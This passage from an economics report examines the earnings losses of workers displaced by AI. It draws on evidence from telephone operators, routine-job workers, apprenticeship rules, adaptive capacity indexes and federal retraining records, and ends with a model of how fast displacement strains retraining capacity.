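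Someone who enters a skilled trade probably starts with a shortfall larger than 18 percent, because the apprentice pay scales described earlier imply that newcomers earn 30 to 40 percent less than average. A plausible range for the shortfall is therefore 20 to 40 percent in the first year and 10 to 25 percent after six to ten years.

This is less optimistic than the earlier career calculation, in which a developer who became an electrician started 40 percent below the average and caught up fully by the eleventh year. The next table repeats that calculation but assumes the developer's pay stops catching up at 10 or 25 percent below the average. All other assumptions are the same, and electricians' pay stays flat in the two columns that show losses.

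| Shortfall that never closes | Career loss, age 30 | Career loss, age 55 | Rise in electricians' pay needed, age 30 | Rise in electricians' pay needed, age 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 65% | 129% | 182% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% | 147% | 185% |
| 25% | 65% | 68% | 187% | 208% |

A permanent shortfall matters much more to the 30-year-old, who will work another 25 years after wages stop catching up. But the wage gap itself accounts for most of either worker's loss.

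Someone who finishes an apprenticeship may well reach the average, and a good electrician can exceed it. The 25 percent figure is more realistic for people who take jobs with no clear path to promotion, or who start too late to progress far.

### How far the results apply to professionals

Education doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of technology on earnings after job loss. Braxton and Taska find almost the same effect among workers with at least 14 years of education as among those with less.

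Specialised knowledge may even make the loss worse. In *The Hedgehog's Curse*, Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro (2022) measure how concentrated the knowledge in an occupation is and follow workers through American surveys and Norwegian employment records. They find that one standard deviation more specialisation increases the loss after displacement by 3 to 4 percentage points a year. A tax lawyer would probably find it harder to replace lost income than a general manager.

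Highly paid workers can lose earnings to new technology too. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) links patents to American workers' earnings. Technology that replaces labour lowered the pay of both blue-collar and white-collar workers. Technology that makes labour more productive also lowered the pay of highly paid people already in the affected occupations.

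These results are hard to apply to a displaced developer mainly because the developer may move much further down the pay scale. In Huckfeldt's surveys, people in the reference group who moved down lost 17 percent of their pay. By the break-even formula, destination pay would have to rise by about 20 percent to make up that loss (1 / 0.83 ≈ 1.20). For the average professional who takes an average manual job, it would have to rise by 115 percent, even without a newcomer shortfall.

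Most displaced professionals in the past could presumably find other cognitive work, so they changed occupation much less drastically than a developer who goes into construction would. Pung and Simon (2019) find in *Career Trajectories of Displaced Workers* that earnings fall further the more the skills used in the new job differ from those used in the old one. Such a developer would therefore probably lose considerably more than Huckfeldt's average earnings loss. How much more is uncertain, because estimating it requires extrapolating well beyond the moves that most people in the data made.

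Long-run evidence on workers displaced by AI will also take years to collect. For a developer who lost a job in 2025, the January 2026 survey covers at most about a year of searching or working elsewhere. The six-year comparison that Jacobson and colleagues made in Pennsylvania won't be possible for that developer until 2031.

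## Earlier waves of automation

Some earlier technologies eliminated many jobs long enough ago for researchers to see what followed. The most useful cases are telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s, routine office and factory workers since the 1980s, and American graduates after 2000. Economists have also studied which jobs and tasks automation tends to remove and how this affects pay.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

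Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, callers dialled the number themselves and equipment at the exchange made the connection. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer in 1920. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies mechanised exchanges serving more than half the network.

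*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched from telephone operators to mechanical switching at different times. Some of the timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The main sample covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940, usually all at once. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Most operators were young, white, American-born women, and nearly 2 percent of that group's local jobs disappeared.

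To learn what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers traced them through family trees on a genealogy website. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, then compared cities that had switched with cities that had not.

| Effect of the switch, up to ten years later | All operators | Aged 26 or over at the start |
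|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 to 9 points less likely | 12 to 14 points less likely |
| Working at all | 4 points less likely | 7 points less likely |
| Typical pay of their occupation, if working | About 5.6% lower | About 3 to 4% lower |

Older operators were more likely to stop working altogether. The effects look small partly because most young operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. The switch cut the share who stayed by about a third.

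The 5.6 percent probably understates how much pay the women lost. The census didn't ask about pay until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assign each woman the 1940 median pay of women in her occupation. A former operator who had just become a typist is therefore assigned typical typist pay, which leaves out any amount by which newcomers earned less. They also cite a 1933 report by the Women's Bureau, part of the Department of Labor, on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs in other industries, most often in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less once they were working again.

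### The women who never became operators

Girls who left school after their city had switched could no longer become operators, yet they were about as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts. The estimated change in their employment rate is close to zero, but it is imprecise and doesn't firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Women aged 21 to 25 went into secretarial work that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and the typical pay of their occupations hardly changed. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

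Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that pay fell in the occupations these women entered, but their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The data are therefore a weak test of whether crowding lowers pay. In the supply-and-demand formula used earlier, with an elasticity of 1 and no new demand, spreading 1.5 percent of workers across all other jobs would lower pay by about 1.5 percent, which is too small a fall for their data to detect.

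The stronger evidence that demand grew is that most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that some lawyers and doctors had wanted such help for years but had been competing with the telephone company for the same workers. They don't find the same pattern of growth for waitresses.

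Cheaper or better telephone service doesn't explain the new jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their prices after switching to dialling, which saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, so the scale effect was tiny. Young white women also didn't push other groups out of these occupations, since their share of the jobs stayed the same.

The recovery also depended on local conditions. Young women's employment did fall after a switch in the cities that the early years of the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities with a lot of manufacturing adjusted less well, probably because factories there mostly hired men.

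The operators and the school-leavers lived in the same cities and could see the same vacancies, but the operators had spent years on a skill few other employers wanted. A 16-year-old had no such skill to lose and could learn to type instead. Telephone companies also seem to have cut mainly junior posts. The share of the industry's operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 59 percent in 1930 to 28 percent in 1940. A 45-year-old developer today is in the position of the older operators. A student who chooses an electrical apprenticeship over a computer science degree is more like the school-leavers, so the good results for that group are weak evidence of how the developer will fare.

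### Routine jobs since the 1980s

As computers and industrial machinery took over routine work such as bookkeeping and assembly, the share of Americans in routine jobs shrank. Economists who study this decline usually divide the other occupations into "abstract" work, which is professional and managerial, and "manual" work. Their manual group is narrower than the one used so far because they count factory production as routine. It consists mainly of low-paid services such as care, cleaning and food preparation.

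Cortes's *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* reports that men who stayed in routine jobs had much slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who left for lower-skilled manual work. His 2016 study followed workers in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics from 1976 to 2007. *Labor Market Polarization with Hand-to-Mouth Households* (Wacks, 2024) reprints the main estimates of how movers' real hourly pay changed compared with that of workers who stayed in routine jobs.

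| Time since the move began | To manual work | To professional or managerial work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −11.2% | +3.4% |
| 2 years | −14.3% | +5.9% |
| 4 years | −3.5% | +8.5% |
| 10 years | +11.5% | +16.3% |

Wacks gets similar results with data up to 2017, but also finds a lot of variation around the averages. In the first year, 58 percent of those who moved to manual work took a pay cut, as did 42 percent of those who moved to professional or managerial work.

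The ten-year gain for people who entered manual work is probably the most encouraging result in this history, but it is measured against people who stayed in their old occupations, whose own pay was doing badly. If stayers' real pay had fallen by 10 percent over the decade, a mover who did 11.5 percent better than them would only be back at their old wage (0.90 × 1.115 ≈ 1.00). Part of the gain may therefore come from a negative $h$, the change in pay in the old occupation.

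Many of these workers also chose to move, some presumably because they had found a good opening. People who lost their jobs and took whatever was available would probably have done worse. The ten-year figure also excludes anyone who was no longer earning a wage by then.

The pay gap they crossed was also fairly small. At May 2025 wages, an average office support or production worker earns about 1.3 times as much as a healthcare support worker and 1.4 times as much as a food service worker. For the average professional, the ratios are about 2.6 and 2.8. An extra 11.5 percent over ten years would close much of the smaller gaps but little of the larger ones.

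Even a temporary pay cut can be hard to afford. Wacks finds that about 35 percent of households headed by a routine worker had little or no money they could quickly draw on. Those workers were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely than other routine workers to leave routine work over the next two years. Their lack of savings may not be the reason, since people who don't plan to change jobs may also see less need to save. In Wacks's model, temporary payments to people who move from routine to professional work speed up these moves and raise total output. Displaced developers probably have more savings than most routine workers, but they face a much larger pay cut that may be permanent.

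Routine workers could also do well by staying in their jobs, if the work changed. Using German survey and employment records covering 25 years, Uhlendorff and co-authors found that workers in occupations that remained routine suffered wage penalties, while pay held steady or rose in those that became less routine.

### Why pay in service jobs rose for a time

If displaced workers crowd into low-paid services, pay there should fall unless demand grows. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) shows that employment and pay in "service occupations" both grew between 1980 and 2005, which suggests that demand grew faster than supply. The term covers jobs such as cleaning, food service, childcare, hairdressing and security, not the whole service sector.

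Autor and Dorn compared local labour markets across the United States. Places that started with more routine jobs adopted computers faster and moved more of their less educated workers into service jobs. Pay there grew at both the bottom and the top of the wage scale. They argue that automation made goods cheaper, but people didn't want to spend all of the savings on more goods. People also wanted restaurant meals, haircuts and childcare, which computers couldn't provide. The same complementarity drives the scale effect in Kording and Marinescu's model.

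Places with more routine jobs also attracted more highly educated workers, who could afford to buy such services. Computers had made many of these workers more productive, so their incomes were rising. AI could weaken this source of demand if it displaces the lawyers and developers who buy these services, as in the Citrini scenario.

Service pay had been growing, but Autor notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that it fell after 2000, even though service employment grew faster than before. He suggests that pay fell because people who would once have had routine jobs were now competing for service work. Evidence on graduates from the same years suggests that some of this pressure may have started in higher-skilled occupations.

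### Graduates who moved down the job ladder after 2000

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) describe what is probably the closest precedent for knowledge workers entering manual work. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, they argue that American employers' demand for professional and managerial work grew strongly until about 2000 and then declined, while the number of graduates kept rising. Graduates increasingly took jobs that less educated people used to do, such as clerical and sales work. The less educated workers in turn moved into manual jobs, and some of the least educated stopped working.

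The share of employment in professional and managerial jobs grew through the 1980s and 1990s but largely stopped growing after 2000. Graduates' jobs had also been getting more demanding, but became less so after 2000. Among people without degrees, work shifted towards manual jobs and employment rates fell. These findings come from large government surveys of households.

In their explanation, much professional work builds something that lasts, such as a company's software and the procedures for using it. Suppose a company wants 100 computer systems and adds 20 a year for five years. Each system takes one person a year to build, and a tenth of the existing systems need replacing every year. In the fifth year, the company needs 28 people, 20 to add systems and 8 to replace old ones. In the sixth year, it has all the systems it wants and needs only 10 people for replacements. Its demand for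 skilled workers falls by almost two-thirds, even though it uses more technology than ever.

Who loses depends on whether displaced workers push others into lower-paid jobs. At May 2025 wages, a professional who takes an average sales or office job goes from $50.41 to $25.50 an hour. If this pushes a clerk into an average manual job, the clerk goes from $25.50 to $23.40. Together they lose $27.01 an hour, the same amount the professional would have lost by going straight into manual work. Each extra step spreads the same total loss over more people, as long as newcomers earn the average for their new occupation. If the last worker displaced ends up without a job, total pay falls further.

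There is reason to be cautious about this account, because the surveys compare one year's graduates with another's and don't track individuals moving from professional to clerical jobs. Much of the change could come from new graduates starting in lower-level jobs, which would cost them less than a mid-career professional loses when displaced.

A growing supply of graduates could also produce a similar pattern, even if demand for skill didn't fall. The economists Goux and Maurin find that higher-level and intermediate jobs both became more common in France, but not fast enough to absorb the growing number of people with qualifications. More graduates had to compete for lower-level jobs, and unemployment among people without qualifications stayed very high. But in the United States, the number of graduates had been rising for decades before 2000, so supply alone doesn't easily explain why the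 trend changed when it did.

The timing has other possible explanations. The technology boom of the late 1990s collapsed in 2000, and a recession followed in 2001. Competition from Chinese imports then grew, and a much deeper recession began at the end of 2007. Any of these could have reduced employers' demand for graduates or pushed less educated workers out of their jobs. The government also changed how it classifies occupations in the early 2000s, which makes small shifts between groups hard to measure across the change.

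The pay advantage of a degree grew more slowly after 2000 but did not collapse. This can be consistent with a fall in demand for skill, because graduates who move into lower-paid jobs also hurt workers without degrees. Both groups can lose pay while the ratio between their wages stays about the same.

The evidence that workers moved down seems stronger than the evidence for why they did. The pattern suggests that a displaced developer would usually move first to other office work, where a degree still helps in getting hired. The precedent is discouraging for people already in manual work, because neither this account nor Autor's later figures show manual pay rising enough to offset the effect of new arrivals.

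### Losing a job that paid above the alternatives

Some workers earn more than they could in any other job open to them, for reasons other than skill. The employer may have a strong union, for example, or may pay extra to discourage people from leaving. Economists call the difference a rent. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, the wage for a task is

$$\text{wage} = \text{base wage} \times \mu$$

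where the base wage is what similar workers earn in jobs without rents, and $\mu$ is at least 1. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions doesn't count as a rent.

Employers have the strongest reason to automate the tasks where $\mu$ is high. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour but would earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $24. If the employer buys the machine, it saves $3 an hour and the worker loses $7. The economy as a whole loses $4 an hour, because it spends $24 on the machine to free a worker whose time is worth $20 in other jobs.

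Acemoglu and Restrepo test this with American data from 1980 to 2016. They estimate rents in several ways, including from pay differences between similar workers in different industries and occupations, and from how rarely people quit. In the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most for workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of their group, where one would expect jobs with high rents. On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives. Someone who loses such a job and takes the next best one therefore earns about 26 percent less (1 − 1/1.35), even with no loss of skill.

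These lost rents account for about a fifth of the fall in relative pay among exposed groups, and lower demand for their work accounts for most of the rest. Workers can reduce the newcomer shortfall by gaining experience in a new occupation, but that experience doesn't bring back a rent that came from the old employer or industry.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that automation always creates much extra demand for the remaining work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that 60 to 90 percent of this gain was lost because automation removed so many high-rent jobs. The net gain was therefore about 1 percent at most. With a gain that small, extra demand could hardly have raised manual pay enough to compensate anyone, though AI may well raise productivity by much more.

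It is unclear how much of a developer's salary is rent. Some of it pays for scarce skill, but very profitable software companies may also share profits with staff. Licences can create rents in professions such as law and medicine, though they may also slow automation by reserving some tasks for licensed people.

### When automation removes expert or simple tasks

Pay also depends on which of an occupation's tasks automation removes. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose jobs forty years ago looked likely to disappear. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with harder work such as resolving discrepancies. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, which left inventory clerks mostly counting and stocking shelves. The last column of the table multiplies the changes in wages and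 employment, assuming that hours per worker stayed the same.

| Occupation | Wages | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

Wages for accounting clerks rose 39 percent, but about a third of their jobs disappeared, and total pay in the occupation fell slightly. The people who lost those jobs did not receive that increase. Inventory work absorbed large numbers of new workers, but at lower pay.

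The two cases fit a broader pattern. Autor and Thompson examined 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in each job's task descriptions was. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. When requirements fell, the reverse happened. The measure may miss physical skills that people rarely describe in technical words, so it could work less well for roofing than for accounting.

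For displaced professionals, this creates a trade-off between getting into a manual occupation and earning well there. Suppose AI on a phone could help a beginner find the fault in an electrical circuit. Beginners would become useful sooner, so their pay might be only 20 percent below the average electrician's instead of 40 percent. But if more people could then do the work and electricians' pay fell by 13 percent, as it did for inventory clerks, a beginner would earn 70 percent of today's average (0.87 × 0.80) instead of 60 percent. Existing electricians would lose 13 percent of their pay, and the newcomer, once fully trained, would also earn 13 percent less than electricians do today.

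New kinds of expertise may appear too. Autor and Thompson note that government statistics had no category for web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. But they add that the people who gain from new expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise lost its value. Few displaced factory workers, for example, became programmers. The benefits can also take longer than a career to reach everyone. During the Industrial Revolution, about five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

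### How far these cases resemble AI

The difference between people already in an occupation and those who enter it later is likely to carry over to AI, because it comes from how much job-specific skill people have to lose rather than from anything particular to telephones. The incentive to automate jobs with high rents should carry over too, and AI may make it possible to automate more professional jobs.

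The wage gaps that workers crossed in these earlier waves were smaller than the gap between professional and manual work. In cities that switched, operators who were working ended up in occupations that paid about 6 percent less than those of operators elsewhere. Routine workers who moved into services left occupations that paid perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 times as much. Average professional pay is 2.15 times average manual pay, and no group in these studies is known to have crossed that gap in large numbers, let alone made up the loss.

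Past workers also had more occupations to move into. Mechanical switching replaced telephone operators but not typists, so young women could find other office work at similar pay. AI also threatens many of the occupations most similar to a displaced worker's own, as in Fan's model. Employers may well find new work for people, as they did for secretaries, but if AI can also do the new office tasks, that work will have to depend on physical labor, personal contact or human responsibility.

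Workers could find AI easier or harder to adjust to than these earlier cases, depending on how fast it spreads. Each city lost most of its operator jobs almost overnight, but the national changeover took decades, so an operator could move to a city that still used switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross expected most modern automation to arrive more gradually than a local switch, which would give young people time to choose other careers. But AI companies can release a new system to employers everywhere on the same day. Employers may still take years to reorganise their work around it, but a developer whose local employers stop hiring can't count on finding a city that AI has not reached.

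## Transferable skills, licences and retraining

The manual jobs that would cut a displaced professional's pay least are also among the hardest to enter. A software developer could probably start within weeks as a construction labourer, where the wage gap is 2.85. The gap for electricians is only 2.07, but a beginner has to find an apprenticeship and then earn much less than the trade's average for several years.

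### How to become an electrician

New electricians typically need a high school diploma but no experience in a related job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. SkillUp, a careers website, says the usual apprenticeship lasts four or five years, with about 2,000 paid hours a year plus classes in electrical theory, mathematics and safety. Apprentices are employees from the first day and pay no tuition. The earlier career calculation included $10,000 for training, but removing it reduces the developer's loss by less than one percentage point, because nearly all of the loss comes from lower pay.

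IBEW Local 13, an electricians' union branch in southeast Iowa, starts apprentices at $20.01 an hour, or about $40,000 for 2,000 hours. The table compares that rate with national average pay in three kinds of cognitive work.

| Old job | Wage gap with the average electrician | Wage gap with a new apprentice | Pay cut at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer ($71.20) | 2.07 | 3.56 | 72% |
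| Average professional or manager ($50.41) | 1.47 | 2.52 | 60% |
| Payroll clerk ($28.67) | 0.83 | 1.43 | 30% |

The payroll clerk would eventually earn more as an electrician on average pay, but would first have to take a 30 percent pay cut. Developers in Iowa probably earn less than the national average, so their actual gap may be smaller than 3.56. In New York City, where the starting rate on public works is $19.25, the gap may be larger.

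Most states require electricians to hold a licence, so someone who learned wiring at home could not legally do most of the work unsupervised. Pay rules can also keep beginners out. According to the New York City Comptroller, contractors on the city's public works may pay apprentice rates only to people in a registered programme. They must pay any other beginner the full rate for the trade, which gives them little reason to hire one.

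Supervision rules also limit the number of apprentices. In the Comptroller's example, a contractor needs one qualified worker for the first apprentice and four more for each additional one, so a firm with 21 qualified electricians could train six apprentices.

If a similar rule limited apprentices to a fifth of the country's 821,000 electrician jobs, about 33,000 people could start five-year apprenticeships each year. Five percent of software developers, or 85,000 people, would be enough to fill every place for more than two and a half years. They would also compete with younger applicants. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the number of registered apprentices aged 24 or under rose by 20 percent from 2022 to 2024, though not necessarily because of AI.

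### Office skills, physical work and age

Some office skills are useful in the trades. Arizona State University lists estimating costs, keeping records and ordering supplies among electricians' tasks, and a former project manager might do all three well. It also lists digging trenches and lifting heavy objects, and a new apprentice will probably do more of that than estimating.

Management experience may later raise the developer's pay in the trade. In IBEW Local 11's *Inside Wireman's Agreement Rates* (2026), a union pay scale for Los Angeles, a foreman earns 12.6 percent more than a qualified electrician and a general foreman 25.2 percent more. Adding 25.2 percent to the national average for electricians would reduce the ratio of the developer's old salary to the new one from 2.07 to 1.65, so even as a general foreman the developer could earn well below the old salary.

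Older workers have less time to reach those positions, and they already lose more when they change jobs. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) calculates that displaced workers aged 20 to 34 in the January 2024 survey who had found new jobs earned on average about 5 percent less than before, adjusted for inflation. The average loss was about 8 percent for those aged 35 to 54 and about 26 percent for those aged 55 to 67.

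### An index of workers' capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combine several of these factors in an "adaptive capacity index". It covers 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of American workers, and gives each occupation a score based on four things:

- **Savings.** The typical worker's wealth, without homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
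- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job density.** The number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre limit extreme values, then measure each of the four factors in standard deviations from its average. They average the results with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation has more capacity to adapt than 75 percent of American workers.

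In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) find that AI exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated (0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers in the sample, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. Most of these 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work, and 86 percent are women.

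| Highly exposed occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

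Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers are well paid but have only moderate scores among highly exposed occupations, because they have more specialised skills or tend to be older.

### Why capacity to cope does not protect pay

Across occupations, AI exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Professionals therefore score well largely because they have money to live on while they look for work, so a high score doesn't mean a displaced worker will earn as much as before.

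Savings seem to do little to raise pay in the next job. Manning and Aguirre cite Card and colleagues (2007), who found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but produced no economically significant wage gain. They also cite Nekoei and Weber (2017), who found that nine extra weeks of unemployment benefit in Austria raised pay in the next job by only 0.5 percent.

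A developer who becomes an average electrician loses about $76,600 a year. Savings of $150,000 would cover that loss for about two years, which might be enough time to sell a house or finish part of an apprenticeship. In the earlier calculation, a 30-year-old lost about $2.1 million over the rest of their career.

Transferable skills have a more direct effect on pay. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016), also cited in the paper, found that a 10-point increase in transferability goes with earnings losses that are 1 to 4 percent smaller. But the index measures how similar occupations are without considering what they pay. For occupation $i$, the transferability score is

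$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j n_j\,(1+q_j)\,\text{similarity}_{ij}}{\sum_j n_j\,(1+q_j)}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of jobs in occupation $j$ and $q_j$ is the growth that the government projects for it by 2034. Suppose a developer has two possible destinations. One has a million jobs and a similarity of 0.9, and the other has three million jobs and a similarity of 0.5. If neither grows, the score is 0.60. If AI then eliminates half the jobs in the closer occupation, the score falls only to 0.56, though the developer's best alternative has become much harder to get into. The score would also be the same if the larger occupation paid half as much.

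That weakness matters because AI may affect many similar occupations at once, as it does in Fan's model of skill distance. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is most informative when one person loses a job and related occupations stay stable. If AI affects a group of related occupations, they write, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' own characteristics.

In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, the economist Papanikolaou (2025) comments on an earlier version of the index. His main objection is that exposure to AI is not the same as displacement. Demand for an occupation is more likely to fall if AI affects all its tasks than if it takes over only a few.

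Papanikolaou also points out that workers can lose their jobs while demand for their occupation grows. He cites his research with Kogan and colleagues, in which technology that made labour more productive lowered the pay of highly paid people already in the affected occupations. Older workers also had large losses, while new entrants gained. He takes the highly paid workers' losses as a sign that the skills they were paid for did not transfer easily.

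This is a strong reason not to treat high-paid workers as safe. The index gives each occupation one score, so it can't distinguish a senior developer with expertise in one company's systems from a junior colleague who could more easily start again. Papanikolaou suggests weighting the four factors by how much each reduces workers' losses, instead of equally. If losses were measured in pay, savings would probably get much less weight.

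### What federal training achieves

The main American programme for retraining displaced workers operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from this programme and its predecessor to compare workers who received training with similar people who received only job-search help. The records cover more than 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023, but many lack information on occupation, so the main results use 108,215 of these periods.

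Hyman and colleagues match each trainee with someone who left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupation group and the same fifth of AI exposure. Among these people, they choose the one most similar in age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. The two groups had earned almost the same amounts before entering the programme, which makes the comparison more credible. The table shows how much more trainees earned per quarter than the comparison group, on average, in the nine months after they left. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

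| | High AI exposure | Low AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| By the occupation the trainee came from | $1,466 | $1,945 |
| By the occupation the trainee aimed for | $1,039 | $2,272 |

People from highly exposed occupations gained about 25 percent less from retraining than others. The gap by target occupation was larger, with people who trained for highly exposed work gaining less than half as much as people who trained for less exposed work. Part of that gap may reflect who chose each kind of training, since those who aimed for highly exposed occupations had earned more beforehand.

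In a later version with data to 2024, the gain for people from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. That supports leaving exposed work, but in the 2025 version they also link the large recent gains to a shortage of workers. Those gains could shrink if many displaced people applied for the same jobs.

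None of these figures shows that trainees recovered their old pay. For example, a worker who used to earn $11,000 a quarter might earn $7,000 after job-search help alone and $8,500 with training. This counts as a gain of $1,500 from training, even though the worker still earns 23 percent less than before.

Trainees from highly exposed occupations spent about 1.9 quarters longer in the programme than their comparison group. If that delayed their return to a job at their old pay, the average gain would take about three and a half years to make up for the lost pay. The loss was probably smaller, because 30 percent of the trainees had a job when they enrolled and many in the comparison group were also out of work.

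Hyman and colleagues can't fully rule out that people who choose training are more determined or better connected than people who don't. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) notes that older randomised trials, which avoid this problem, found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings.

Jacobs and Canedy analyse 23 million records, mostly of people who received only lighter help such as job-search assistance. About 5 percent of participants received training. Among those with adequate data, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Apprenticeships had the best results but made up 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24. Success rates fell with age.

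### Who enrols

Software developers differ from the typical trainee. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, trainees had most often worked as customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations were 40 years old on average, 35 percent had a college degree, and 42 percent counted as low-income. They had earned about $44,000 a year in 2010 dollars, or roughly $65,000 in 2025 prices, compared with $148,100 for the average developer.

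Training can help a worker on modest pay move into a better-paid occupation. The clearest cases in the study by Hyman and colleagues are nursing assistants who earn the credential to work as registered nurses. The new job pays more and is no more exposed to AI than the old one. Customer service representatives more often ended up in physical jobs, such as driving trucks or moving goods.

Developers start from too high a salary for the same gains to make up their loss. Even a gain of $3,000 a quarter in 2010 dollars would be about $18,000 a year in 2025 prices, less than a quarter of what the developer loses by becoming an average electrician. Professionals might gain more from training than lower-paid workers do, but these records contain too little evidence on professionals to tell. Hyman and colleagues also leave white-collar workers to later research.

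### Why faster displacement costs more

Training programmes, employers and licensing bodies can take only a limited number of people at a time. In the January 2026 survey, 3.3 million long-tenured workers had lost jobs over three years, or about 1.1 million a year. Levy Yeyati reports that only 37,119 displaced workers received federal training under the 2014 act in the 2024 programme year. Most people find work by other routes, but those have limits too, such as the number of qualified electricians who can supervise apprentices.

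Levy Yeyati models what happens when the same number of people lose their jobs over a shorter time. If $U$ is the number of displaced workers still retraining or searching, the number who find new work each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the largest number of people the system can handle in a year, and $\rho_0$ is the rate at which each person would finish if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets $\rho_0$ at 1.26 a year, using federal training records, and $Z$ at 2.6 percent of the workforce in the main scenario. If the queue stayed the same length and nobody gave up, the average wait would be as follows.

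| People in the queue | Average time to a new job |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 10 months |
| 2% of the workforce | 15 months |
| 10% of the workforce | 3.8 years |

Long waits lead some people to leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. A rush of newcomers lowers pay in the occupations they enter, which gives the people still waiting another reason to give up.

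The two scenarios differ only in how fast AI displaces workers. In both, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work and has already taken over a tenth of that. The remaining displacement affects 31.5 percent of the workforce, or about 49 million people at today's employment.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
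| Workforce displaced per year at the peak | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |

At today's employment level, the faster transition would push nearly 9 million more people out of the labour force. Each extra person in the queue also delays others. At the peak of the slower transition, one additional displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers don't pay that cost, so they may automate sooner than would be best for society.

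Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that it is worthwhile if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least a further 12.0 percent, counting only market output. The threshold falls to 7.2 percent if he values the time outside work of people who leave at 58 percent of their lost earnings. The OECD estimates he uses for comparison imply gains of about 4 to 9 percent over ten years, so it is unclear whether faster adoption is worthwhile.

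The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured $Z$. The main scenario sets it equal to the peak number of displaced workers per year under slow adoption. If capacity were twice as large, the threshold would fall from 7.2 percent to 3.4 percent. If capacity were half as large, the threshold would rise to 9.0 percent, but it falls again at even lower capacities because so many people then leave even under slow adoption. The threshold would also fall to 3.8 percent if AI eventually took over 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent.

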